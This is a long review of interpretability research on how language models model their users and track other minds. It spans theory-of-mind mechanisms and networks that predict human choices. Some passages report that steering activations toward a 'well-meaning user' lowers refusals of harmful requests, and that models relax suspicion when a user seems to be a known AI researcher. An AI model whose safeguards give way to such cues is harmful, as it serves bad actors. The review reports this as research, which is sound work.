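Users sometimes tell a chatbot who they are and then talk about something stereotypical of another group. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied this with 14,000 conversations built from templates. In some, the user began by stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and in others the user gave no such information. Each conversation had six rounds of requests about foods, drinks, hobbies or the user's character. The items were either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of some group, like beer for men and miso soup for Asian users.

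They trained their probes only on the opening introductions, including those that gave no information, so that the probes could output "no information". They then applied the probes later in conversations with three open models. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics from a user who had never mentioned race, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

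When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers, so asking directly would have missed the assumption. Indirect requests sometimes revealed it. For example, when the user asked for a story about themselves at a festival of their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

In the conversations where a stereotype conflicted with what the user had said about themselves, Gemma's probe often matched the stereotype. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, it matched the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated group in 24% to 39%. The other models' probes mostly matched what the user had said, except about gender, where Llama's probe was wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

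Some of these readings may reflect the probes more than the models. In neutral conversations where nobody had mentioned age, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", which the models had little reason to infer from a user's liking for bread and water. But Gemma's behaviour also changed in gender clashes, where its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

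Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by steering. When they pushed the activations towards the group the user had stated, the models gave that group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. When the push was too strong, the models answered with only the name of the group. Pushing towards "no information" failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. The probe can tell introductions with personal details from those without, but steering along its "no information" direction evidently doesn't stop the model from guessing.

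### What the model assumes and what is true

A model can be wrong about its user, so the user's real traits are a poor guide to the model's assumptions about them. The research organisation Transluce instead measures the assumption on which the model's replies depend, which it calls a revealed belief. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that gives the rate for the euro has treated the user as living in France, whether or not that is right.

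In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained question-answering decoders. They paired a description of a user, such as someone who exercises a few times a month, with a request whose answer depends on that description, such as how many calories to eat. They kept only the pairs where the model's reply fitted the description. As in LatentQA, the decoders received activations from the request alone.

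They tested the decoders on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had filled in a survey about themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder named the user's gender correctly in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases, and did so more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender. Such a probe learns to use any clues to gender in the activations, including clues that the model doesn't act on.

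For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the decoder scored 47% on gender, compared with 26% for asking the model an open question and 6% for asking a multiple-choice question. Guessing "male" or "female" at random would do about as well as the decoder, so the comparison is stronger evidence that asking is unreliable than that the decoder is accurate. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

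Revealed beliefs are hard to measure too, because the question can create the belief. When the researchers asked the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. For PRISM, they found only two requests without a heavy bias, a Wikipedia-style fact box and an obituary. These worked only for gender and only in the smaller model.

A decoder's reading can also change with little change in the model's behaviour. Choi and colleagues edited a model's activations until the decoder's answer changed to a chosen trait. The model's behaviour barely changed when the decoder read a single middle layer, but it usually changed when the decoder read every layer. As a further check, they used circuit tracing to find small groups of neurons that affected the country a model assigned to its user: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they amplified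 the France neurons while the model processed a message about kimchi stew, both the model's answer and the decoder's reading moved towards France, although the decoder had not been trained on edits of this kind.

### Reading ordinary conversations

In all the training data described so far, researchers supplied the user's traits. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the model's own answers about the user. The data came from about 58,000 existing texts, roughly half of them real conversations with chatbots and half prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. After each text, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 of the user's traits, from income to whether the user means well. They averaged the answers over different wordings and orders of the options, and used the result as the training target.

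They then trained two small matrices, A and B, to carry those answers from one copy of the model to another. The first copy reads the conversation. A compresses its activation h at the last token into 128 numbers:

v = A h

The second copy sees only the question about the user. B turns the 128 numbers back into an activation and adds it to the second copy's own:

h′ = h₂ + B v

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. The second copy never receives the conversation, so any information it uses about the user must come through v.

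For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary probes on messages that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on the natural conversations. (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) Probes trained on the natural conversations scored about 0.7 there and between 0.52 and 0.72 on the messages with explicit cues. So a probe that learns how "I am a woman" changes the activations may not detect when the model has inferred that the user is a woman. This is a serious caution for studies that rely on stated traits, but the comparison isn't quite even, because probes are scored against the model's own multiple-choice answer on natural conversations and against the trait in the cue on explicit messages.

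The 128 numbers also worked better for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with them flipped 78% of the model's answers about a trait to the chosen value, compared with 21% for a direction computed from the full activations and 13% for a random direction. But it also flipped 37% of answers about traits it wasn't meant to change. The user model behaves more like a general impression than a set of separate traits, so changing one trait disturbs others.

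Much of that impression is the same for everyone. Averaged across all conversations, the 128 numbers correspond to a default user who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, though the readings were confident only about the good intentions. Individual users differ only modestly from this default, and the differences are structured similarly in three models from different developers. When researchers aligned two models' numbers with a single rotation and copied a user vector from one model into the other, the second model's answer changed to match the first's in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for random rotations.

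### The user's apparent intentions

Whether a chatbot refuses a request depends partly on who seems to be asking. Holmov and colleagues found that four of the user traits they studied lay along almost the same direction: harmful intent, hostility, distrust of AI and tolerance of its errors. A user's position along that direction predicted whether Llama would refuse a forbidden question, with an AUC of 0.94.

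The request alone could explain that figure. A harmful request makes the person behind it look malicious, so a reading of the request would predict refusal just as well. A better test keeps the request fixed. The researchers gave Llama harmful requests, of which it normally refused 98%. When they steered its activations towards a well-meaning user, it refused 62%. Steering the user's gender had no more effect than steering in a random direction.

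As with the Rolls-Royce question, it is unclear what the direction represents. It could stand for "this user means well" or for "this request is harmless", and the two nearly always go together in the training texts. Steering towards either would reduce refusals, so that effect can't distinguish them. Separating them would require requests with the same wording but different evidence about the person, such as the same question about a drug from a hospital pharmacist and from an angry ex-husband.

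*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a richer structure than a single good-or-bad axis. It sorts what a model may represent about a user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with finer categories. Each of these occupies a subspace, where a position takes two or more numbers to describe instead of the one needed along a single direction. Directions within the subspaces also predict refusals, and steering along them changes the user profile that the model infers.

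The two results may be compatible. Holmov and colleagues took most of their examples of hostile or malicious users from prompts written to defeat safety training, where hostility, distrust and bad intentions probably occur together. Traits that always occur together in the data will look like one trait, even if a model could tell them apart.

More recent models can recognise individual users, not just types of user. Software that lets a model work as an agent often places the user's email address in the model's input, and models can identify some authors from their writing style alone. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User Awareness in Frontier Models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and express less confidence about their own behaviour, when the user appears to be a particular AI researcher or to work at certain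 AI organisations. The effects vary by model and by the person recognised.

### Whose anger is it?

Unlike the user's age, the emotion in the text may change when the chatbot starts to reply. An angry complaint can get a calm answer, so a model that predicts both has to distinguish the user's emotion from the assistant's. A 2026 study of emotion representations examined how models do this, using a two-by-two design that varied whose turn it was, the user's or the assistant's, and whose emotion was being examined.

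The model has one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party, and it uses both sets whether the speaker is the user or the assistant. The two sets are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so a change along one hardly affects a reading taken along the other. The directions for the user's emotions differed between the user's turns and the assistant's. They would have been the same if the model kept one record for the user and another for the assistant.

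Suppose a model's state contains two numbers, the first for the present speaker's anger and the second for the other speaker's. While the model reads a furious message from the user, its state is (1, 0). When it writes a calm reply, the user becomes the other speaker, so the state becomes (0, 1). A probe trained to detect anger in users' messages reads the first number, which during the reply represents the assistant's anger. The probe would therefore output zero, and it would seem that the model no longer represented the user's anger, although the second number still does. So at least for emotions, the model does not store facts about the user in a fixed place in its activations.

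Using the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues found that a model's later training as an assistant also changes what it represents while it is still reading the user's message. A user model found in a chatbot may therefore differ from whatever the same network had when it could only continue text.

### English questions, Russian answers

During development, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA descriptions to look for the reason. According to the descriptions, the model had picked up on slight, misleading cues and become fixed on the idea that the user was "really" a native speaker of another language.

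In one case the model answered an English message in Russian, and the message's mention of vodka did not seem to be the trigger. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the model reached that word, and it still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such conversations, each with a different language, and in all of them the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it.

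This led the researchers to look through the training data, where they found faulty examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. Such examples reward a model for detecting faint traces of Russian in an English prompt and answering in Russian.

The faulty data explain where the habit came from, but not whether the model's internal state was a guess about the user, as the descriptions suggest, or just a tendency to answer certain texts in Russian. NLAs often get details wrong, and all the researchers' checks (the early references to Russian, the swapped drink and the faulty examples) fit both accounts. Transluce's exchange-rate question could help distinguish them. If an early version had assumed the user was Russian, it should have given the rate for the rouble when asked about "the exchange rate with the dollar", even when told to reply in English.

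## How does a language model keep track of what another person believes?

People act on what they believe, so predicting what they will do sometimes requires keeping track of a belief that is false. Psychologists test this part of theory of mind with the false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The person being tested is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move, but someone who goes by where the marble actually is will answer "the box". If Sally had seen the move, "the box" would be correct, and that answer wouldn't show whether the person had kept track of her belief.

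### Passing the test and failing its variations

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, puts GPT-4 at about the level of a six-year-old on false-belief tasks. The stories used in these tasks are famous, so the model may have memorised them. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories that would hardly trouble a person, and GPT-3 failed. Later, a program called ExploreToM searched for difficult stories, and on these GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to zero.

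Newer models do better on altered false-belief stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which reason in writing before they answer. All of them passed the Sally-Anne test. On new stories with seven kinds of alteration, they did well on five and failed almost completely on the other two. In one of the failures, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and Lin moves it while he is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the top of the chest is in plain view, so Adu would see at once that the flower was gone.

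Models can also use beliefs to plan. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and directing the characters between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more across settings.

A model can correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (2024) is a set of stories that leave out giveaway words such as "notices", so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a closed crisp tin. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9%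 of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Adding a reminder about the mental state to the prompt raised the score to 63.2%. The small model evidently had the information it needed but often failed to apply it.

### Two characters, two containers, two drinks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a model represents beliefs. They wrote a set of stories called CausalToM, in which two characters each change the state of one object. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt tells the model that characters know only what they do or see. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes the cup contains,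 unless the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does.

Most of the open models they tried were unreliable at this. They focused on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was right 95% of the time without statements about who can see whom and 92% with them.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels the characters, objects and states by order of appearance, using what they call ordering IDs. Bob, the bottle and beer each get a label meaning "first of its kind", and Carla, the cup and coffee each get one meaning "second". The model copies the labels for Bob and the bottle into the residual stream at the word "beer", and those for Carla and the cup at "coffee".

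When the question arrives, the model copies the labels of the character and object it mentions to the end of the prompt. It then finds the answer in two steps, each of which looks back at the drinks:

| Step | Label at the end of the prompt | Label at "beer" | Label at "coffee" | What the model retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | character 2, object 2 | character 1, object 1 | character 2, object 2 | the label "state 2" |
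| Answer lookback | state 2 | state 1 | state 2 | the word "coffee" |

A lookback works like a pointer in programming, which is a variable that holds the address of a piece of data instead of the data itself. The program follows the address to fetch the data. In a lookback, the label at the end of the prompt is the pointer, the matching label at the drink is the address, and the information the model retrieves is the payload. This suits a model that reads a story before the question, because it can leave the information where it is, with a label attached, and fetch it only if a question requires it.

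To do the matching, attention computes a vector called a query at the end of the prompt and a vector called a key at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more information attention brings from that position to the end of the prompt. Each position's weight is proportional to e^(q·k), where q is the query and k is the key, leaving out a scaling factor.

In a toy version, "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1). Carla and the cup are both second, so the query is (0, 1, 0, 1). The key at "coffee" is the same, so q·k is 2, while the key at "beer" is (1, 0, 1, 0), so q·k is 0. "Coffee" then gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88% of the attention. If training made the query three times as large, "coffee" would get 99.8%.

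If the question is what Bob believes about the cup, the query is (1, 0, 0, 1), which half-matches both drinks and gives each 50%. The right answer is "unknown", but the pseudocode that Prakash and colleagues give for their account covers only full matches, so it doesn't explain how the model gets from a partial match to "unknown".

### Making the model answer "beer"

Prakash and colleagues tested each step by patching, using 80 pairs of stories per experiment. To test the answer lookback, they paired the story above, where the right answer was "coffee", with a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activation at the end of the second prompt into the same place in the first.

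When they copied the activation after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation represented the drink itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either prompt. The copied activation must have represented something like "the first drink", which is tea in the second story but beer in the story the model was now reading. An activation that represented the word "tea", or some general impression of the second story, would not have produced "beer".

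To test the binding lookback, the researchers used two versions of a story with the same words but with the two sentences in opposite order. They replaced the activations at "beer" with those from "beer" in the other version, and did the same for "coffee". This swapped the words' labels without changing the words themselves. When asked about Carla's cup, the model now answered "beer", most reliably when they replaced the activations between layers 33 and 38.

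They also swapped the labels at their source, on the characters and containers. This changed the answer at layers 20 to 34, but only when they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new labels reached both the pointer and the address, so the two still matched and the model mostly kept its original answer. The account predicts this result, which would be hard to explain if the swap had simply damaged the model.

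### When one character can see the other

If the story also includes a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model marks that sentence with another label, a visibility ID, and later uses the label to look back at the sentence. They call this the visibility lookback.

To test it, they patched activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching the visibility sentence alone worked between layers 10 and 23. Patching the question and answer positions alone worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone, but patching both together did. A lookback would produce this pattern, because in those layers the address is in one place and the pointer is in the other, so changing only one breaks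 the match.

In this step, the model probably retrieves the ordering ID of the character being watched, which would let it look up what that character did. The experiments can't distinguish this from other possibilities because they used only two characters.

The largest Llama 3.1 model and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results. When the researchers added a third character, container and drink, Qwen used the same binding and answer lookbacks. But none of the three models reliably solved the three-character stories with statements about who can see whom, and the account doesn't explain why.

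A more basic limitation of CausalToM is that its characters never hold false beliefs. They either know what a container holds or have no belief about it. Prakash and colleagues used an existing benchmark, BigToM, to study false beliefs and found signs of the same steps at similar layers. However, the model encoded the labels along different directions in BigToM, so a tool that reads them in one kind of story may fail in another.

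### Belief and fact in the same story

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how language models handle a conflict between a person's belief and reality. The models read that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is actually red, then complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's actual color.

Steele and colleagues found that the same small set of directions, which they call a slot, holds the colour Anna believes in and the actual colour. A patch they trained to change the models' answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, 87% to 95% as effectively as a patch trained for that purpose.

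Other directions, active at the point where the model answers, determine which colour it gives. The researchers took this component from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object in a third colour, then inserted it into a prompt that would normally produce the real colour, red. The model answered "blue" every time, not the third colour. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the component for belief cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

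A probe on the colour words in one of the Qwen models classified each word perfectly as belonging to a belief or a fact, although the interventions indicate that the model selects between the two at the end of the prompt.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) investigated whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has machinery specifically for minds, using cases where a record is out of date but doesn't belong to a mind. One case was a photograph of a food truck, which still shows the old street after the truck has moved. Another was a copied list in Python code. There, `b = a.copy()` gives b its own copy of the list, which keeps the old values when a changes, whereas `b = a` makes both names refer to the same list. The belief stories in the study included questions about action,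 such as where Alice would go to find the truck.

They patched each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responds to whether a record differs from the present state of the world. A later group, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the answer. The heads that mattered for out-of-date beliefs were largely the same as those that mattered for photographs (a correlation of 0.76) and code (0.90).

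The researchers then extracted a direction for "out of date" from each task and steered 22 of the earlier heads with it. On belief questions, the belief direction raised the score of the alternative answer, relative to the original one, by 20.9 points more than a random direction did. The photograph direction raised it by 23.2 and the code direction by 15.6. So the photograph direction changed the model's prediction of where Alice would go at least as effectively as the belief direction did.

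The sharing was weaker in other combinations. On code questions, the belief and photograph directions had less than 40% of the code direction's effect, so the model doesn't use exactly the same signal for all three tasks.

Sahin and colleagues also changed the signal just before the later heads and watched where those heads attended. Removing it from false-belief stories shifted their attention from the old location to the current one, and adding it to true-belief stories did the reverse. This fits well with the lookback account, in which one signal selects the old or the new record and a lookback fetches it. With only two locations, though, they could not tell whether the signal works as a true pointer or just biases attention towards one of them.

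In people, a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no counterpart to this region in the model, though they don't rule one out. A general mechanism can still produce correct predictions about people. It should help wherever the problem is an outdated record, but we have no reason to expect it to help the model infer what Alice wants or whether she is joking.

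### A few sensitive weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, 2025, a preprint of a study published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*) searched a language model's weights for the ability to track what another person believes. They estimated how strongly each weight affects errors on theory-of-mind questions and selected those with the strongest effect, leaving out the ones that also matter most for ordinary text. They then replaced the selected weights with an average value.

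Changing about 0.003% of the weights in Llama-3-8B cut its average score on theory-of-mind tasks from 62% to 49%. On false-belief stories about a moved object, its score fell from 48% to 20%. Random changes didn't have this effect.

Many of the sensitive weights help produce queries and keys, and they are closely tied to rotary position encoding. This technique rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, so the match between them depends partly on their distance apart. Changing the weights disrupted this matching and directed attention to the wrong words. The researchers found no comparable set of weights in Jamba, a model without rotary encoding.

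The evidence that the weights are specialised for social reasoning is weak, although a press release carried in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs* describes them as a "small, specialized set" for that purpose. The same changes made most of the models worse at repeating a passage of text and at a general knowledge test. Wu and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each model and reported the one that did the most damage to theory of mind, which exaggerates the typical effect. Even with that setting, one model's average theory-of-mind score barely changed.

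The result is consistent with lookbacks, which depend on matching queries with keys. But disrupting that matching would harm any task that requires finding something earlier in the text, and neither study tests whether these weights carry out the lookbacks.

*Mechanist* (2026) reports a more selective effect in the small open model Pythia-1B. An AI system that searches for mechanisms found "belief heads" in the model, which are attention heads that develop during training alongside the ability to answer questions about beliefs. Removing them impaired that ability, while removing random heads changed little.

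### From stories to a live user

All these experiments use short texts with a fixed structure, in which a narrator usually states who saw what. In conversation, a chatbot has to infer this from scattered remarks, and people change their minds. Sahin and colleagues did not test characters who receive several updates, or the varied stories from ExploreToM. Saxena and colleagues found that the models they tested still have difficulty tracking beliefs over time. Llama-3.1-8B was right 20% of the time on a benchmark for this, and 33% when the prompt included solved examples.

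The mechanistic work also concerns open models that answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing can first write that Sally didn't see the move and then refer back to that statement. It may use lookbacks to do so, but its answer then depends on many steps of text as well as on the layers that produce a single word.

None of these studies examines what a chatbot represents about its user's beliefs. Models keep track of emotions by who is speaking, and they may do the same with a user's beliefs, since the user isn't the first or second character in a story.

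An experiment could test whether an assistant tracks its user's outdated beliefs with the same internal signal it uses for outdated photographs in stories. Suppose a user saves a report in one folder, and an assistant with access to the files moves it while the user is away. When the user returns and writes "I'll open the report now", a good assistant will mention the move. Researchers could take the "out of date" direction derived from the photograph stories and remove it from the assistant's activations at that point. If the signal is the same, the assistant should stop giving the warning but still be able to answer correctly when asked where the report is.

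## Can the rule by which a network predicts human choices be extracted?

The stories about Sally and Carla have right answers, which a model can reach by keeping track of who saw what. Real choices are messier because people stay with an option that no longer gives rewards, press the same key out of habit and put too much trust in one expert. A system that predicts people's choices has to account for these tendencies. Psychologists describe such behaviour with short formulas, but networks trained on records of people's choices now often predict it better. If researchers could find out how a network does this, they might be able to write it down as a better formula.

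### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the most ambitious of these networks, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They first collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text, with the instructions first and then everything that one participant saw and chose, trial by trial. Most of this collection, called Psych-101, concerns learning and decisions, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.

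Centaur is the open language model Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on these texts. The researchers added small sets of new weights throughout the network, totaling 0.15% of the original number. They trained only these new weights, and only to predict the participants' choices.

The researchers kept back 10% of the participants for testing. A model's score for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, and a set of established cognitive models averaged 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive model in all but one of the experiments for which such a model existed.

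Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that were not in the training data. One was a version of a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another had three slot machines instead of the two in the most similar training experiments. A third tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101. The table converts their scores into typical probabilities for the choice people made.

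| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Some of Centaur's lead in these comparisons may come from the way the researchers fitted the cognitive models. They fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants, so each model used the same learning speed for everyone. Centaur receives a participant's earlier choices as input and can adjust its predictions to that person's habits. For the three slot machines, the cognitive model also had to use parameters fitted to the two-machine task, and it did little better than guessing.

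Centaur can also simulate a participant, with its own choices fed back to it. In a two-machine task, it earned about as many points as people did and explored the less familiar machine about as much. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of human players' moves but 35% of artificial players' moves. People showed a similar gap.

The researchers then compared Centaur's internal states with brain scans of 94 people doing the task with the magic carpets or an abstract version of it. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression to predict brain activity from the residual stream, and tested it on scans they had set aside. Centaur's states predicted the scans better than Llama's did, and much better than the variables of a conventional cognitive model. In a second comparison, with people reading sentences, the extra training raised the correlation by only 0.007, and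 the gain was not statistically significant at any single layer.

Like a probe, this regression shows only that the network and the brain carry some of the same information, not that they process it in the same steps. The residual stream also gives the regression thousands of variables to fit with, compared with two or three from a formula.

### Prediction without a theory

Many cognitive scientists were unimpressed by Centaur. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) praise Psych-101 but argue that Centaur hasn't faced severe tests and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given odd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. They also argue that even a perfect prediction would not be an explanation.

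Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Even Wrong* that implausible abilities matter because a theory of the mind rules things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. Centaur's design rules out neither, and Orr and colleagues expect that it could learn almost any data with some statistical regularity. They call it a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur's failure to predict artificial players partly answers this objection, since it shows that the trained network is tuned to people. But the objection is about what the same method could have learned from other data, which that test doesn't address.

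They also point out that Llama has about 7,000 weights for every choice in Psych-101, but this overstates the problem because training changed only the added weights, about ten per choice. A more serious gap is that nobody has tested people on the text versions of the experiments. Participants often saw pictures and worked under time pressure, while Centaur received a text description, so their tasks were never quite the same.

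Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on information about the task. They made three altered versions of the text for the four tasks on which it does best. In the first, they deleted the instructions. In the second, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever else the text contained. In the third, they deleted everything except the sequence of keys that the participant had pressed.

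Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the false instruction, and on two tasks when it was given only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions, though it did significantly better with the original text in every comparison.

The false order is a strange test for a system trained to predict people, because the text after it shows a participant who keeps pressing other keys. The sensible prediction is that this person will go on ignoring the order. Deleting the instructions also leaves some information about the task. In one task, participants decide which trees to plant, and the text still reports how many points each decision earned or would have earned.

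The version with only the keys is more revealing because it shows that some of Centaur's lead over the formulas must come from patterns in the sequence of key presses, such as repeating or alternating. If these patterns come from the order in which the experimenters arranged the right answers, Centaur is using a shortcut. But if people tend to press the same key again, Centaur has learned something true about people that the formulas left out. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and a model that used only such habits would still be a poor model of how people think about trees.

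Centaur's makers have said little in reply, and had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's findings when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Orr and colleagues note that the team had already toned down its claims in the published article, after a 2024 draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to about whether Centaur is a theory, because Binz and colleagues themselves describe turning the model into one as the next step. Musslick (2025) defends such simulators by comparing them to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately without modelling how they fold. A simulator can help researchers plan experiments even if it does not explain behaviour.

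### Networks small enough to plot

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained much smaller networks, some with only one to four units. After each trial, a recurrent network updates the values of its units using their previous values, the choice and the reward. It then computes the probability of the next choice from the updated values alone, so those few values hold everything it retains about the past.

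In one of Ji-An and colleagues' datasets, two monkeys made 15,500 choices between two options. One option paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these odds swapped without warning partway through each block of 80 trials. A network with one unit represents its current preference as a single number, so the team could plot how much each possible event (choosing either option, rewarded or not) changes that preference.

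Two familiar theories predict different plots. If the monkey learns a value for each option from its rewards, a failure should move its preference towards indifference. If it reasons about which option is currently the good one, a failure on the left is evidence that the right is better, so its preference should shift all the way to the right. The plot for the network fitted to one monkey's choices was much closer to the first prediction. But its curves bent where the simple learning rule gives straight lines, which means the monkey's speed of learning depended on how strong its preference already was. None of the existing models for the task included this dependence.

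Across the animal experiments, the tiny networks outperformed more than 30 versions of the classical models at predicting choices. Two units were enough for the monkeys, and the hardest task, which mice performed, needed four. Networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while a typical formula has two to ten parameters. To check that the networks weren't fitting noise, Ji-An and colleagues also trained them on simulated animals that followed a known rule. The networks matched but did not exceed the true rule's accuracy in predicting those choices.

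### The term that the formula lacked

The standard learning rule gives each option a value. After each choice, the value of the chosen option moves part of the way towards the reward, which is 1 or 0:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate α sets how far an option's value moves. The chance of choosing left is then σ(β × (left value − right value)). Here σ is the same squeezing function as in a linear probe, and β sets how consistently the animal picks the better option.

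With two units, the state of the network is a point on a plane, and an arrow can show where each event moves it. Under the standard rule, the arrows for an unrewarded choice point towards a value of zero for the chosen option. In the network trained on a monkey's choices, they led to the diagonal, where the two options have equal values. After a failure, the value of the chosen option was drifting towards the value of the other one:

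new value = old value + α × (other option's value − old value)

Compared with the standard rule for an unrewarded choice, this adds one term, α × the other option's value.

Suppose left has a value of 0.8 and right 0.2, α is 0.5 and β is 5, and the monkey keeps choosing left without a reward. After the first failure, the standard rule lowers left's value to 0.8 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.4, and the new rule lowers it to 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.5.

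| Failures on the left | Left's value, standard rule | Chance of left | Left's value, new rule | Chance of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 95% | 0.80 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 73% | 0.50 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.35 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 38% | 0.28 | 59% |
| Very many | 0 | 27% | 0.20 | 50% |

Under the standard rule, the monkey comes to prefer the right after three failures. Under the new rule, failures only weaken its preference for the left, and it needs a reward on the right before it prefers that side.

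The two rules disagree even more when the monkey tries the option it likes less. Suppose left is worth 0.2 and right is worth 0.8. If the monkey picks left and gets nothing, the standard rule lowers the chance of picking left again from 5% to 3%, while the new rule raises it to 18%. A psychologist would be unlikely to propose a rule in which failure makes an option more attractive, but it makes some sense if failure leaves the monkey less sure which option is better.

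Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a learning model, along with a slightly different update after rewards, which the example leaves out. The new model performed better than models in which values fade towards zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. It has four adjustable numbers, so a rule that one can work through on paper captures almost all of what the network had learned about the monkey. This is the third rung of the ladder of understanding, because the rule gives the steps from an event to the network's next prediction.

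### From monkeys to people

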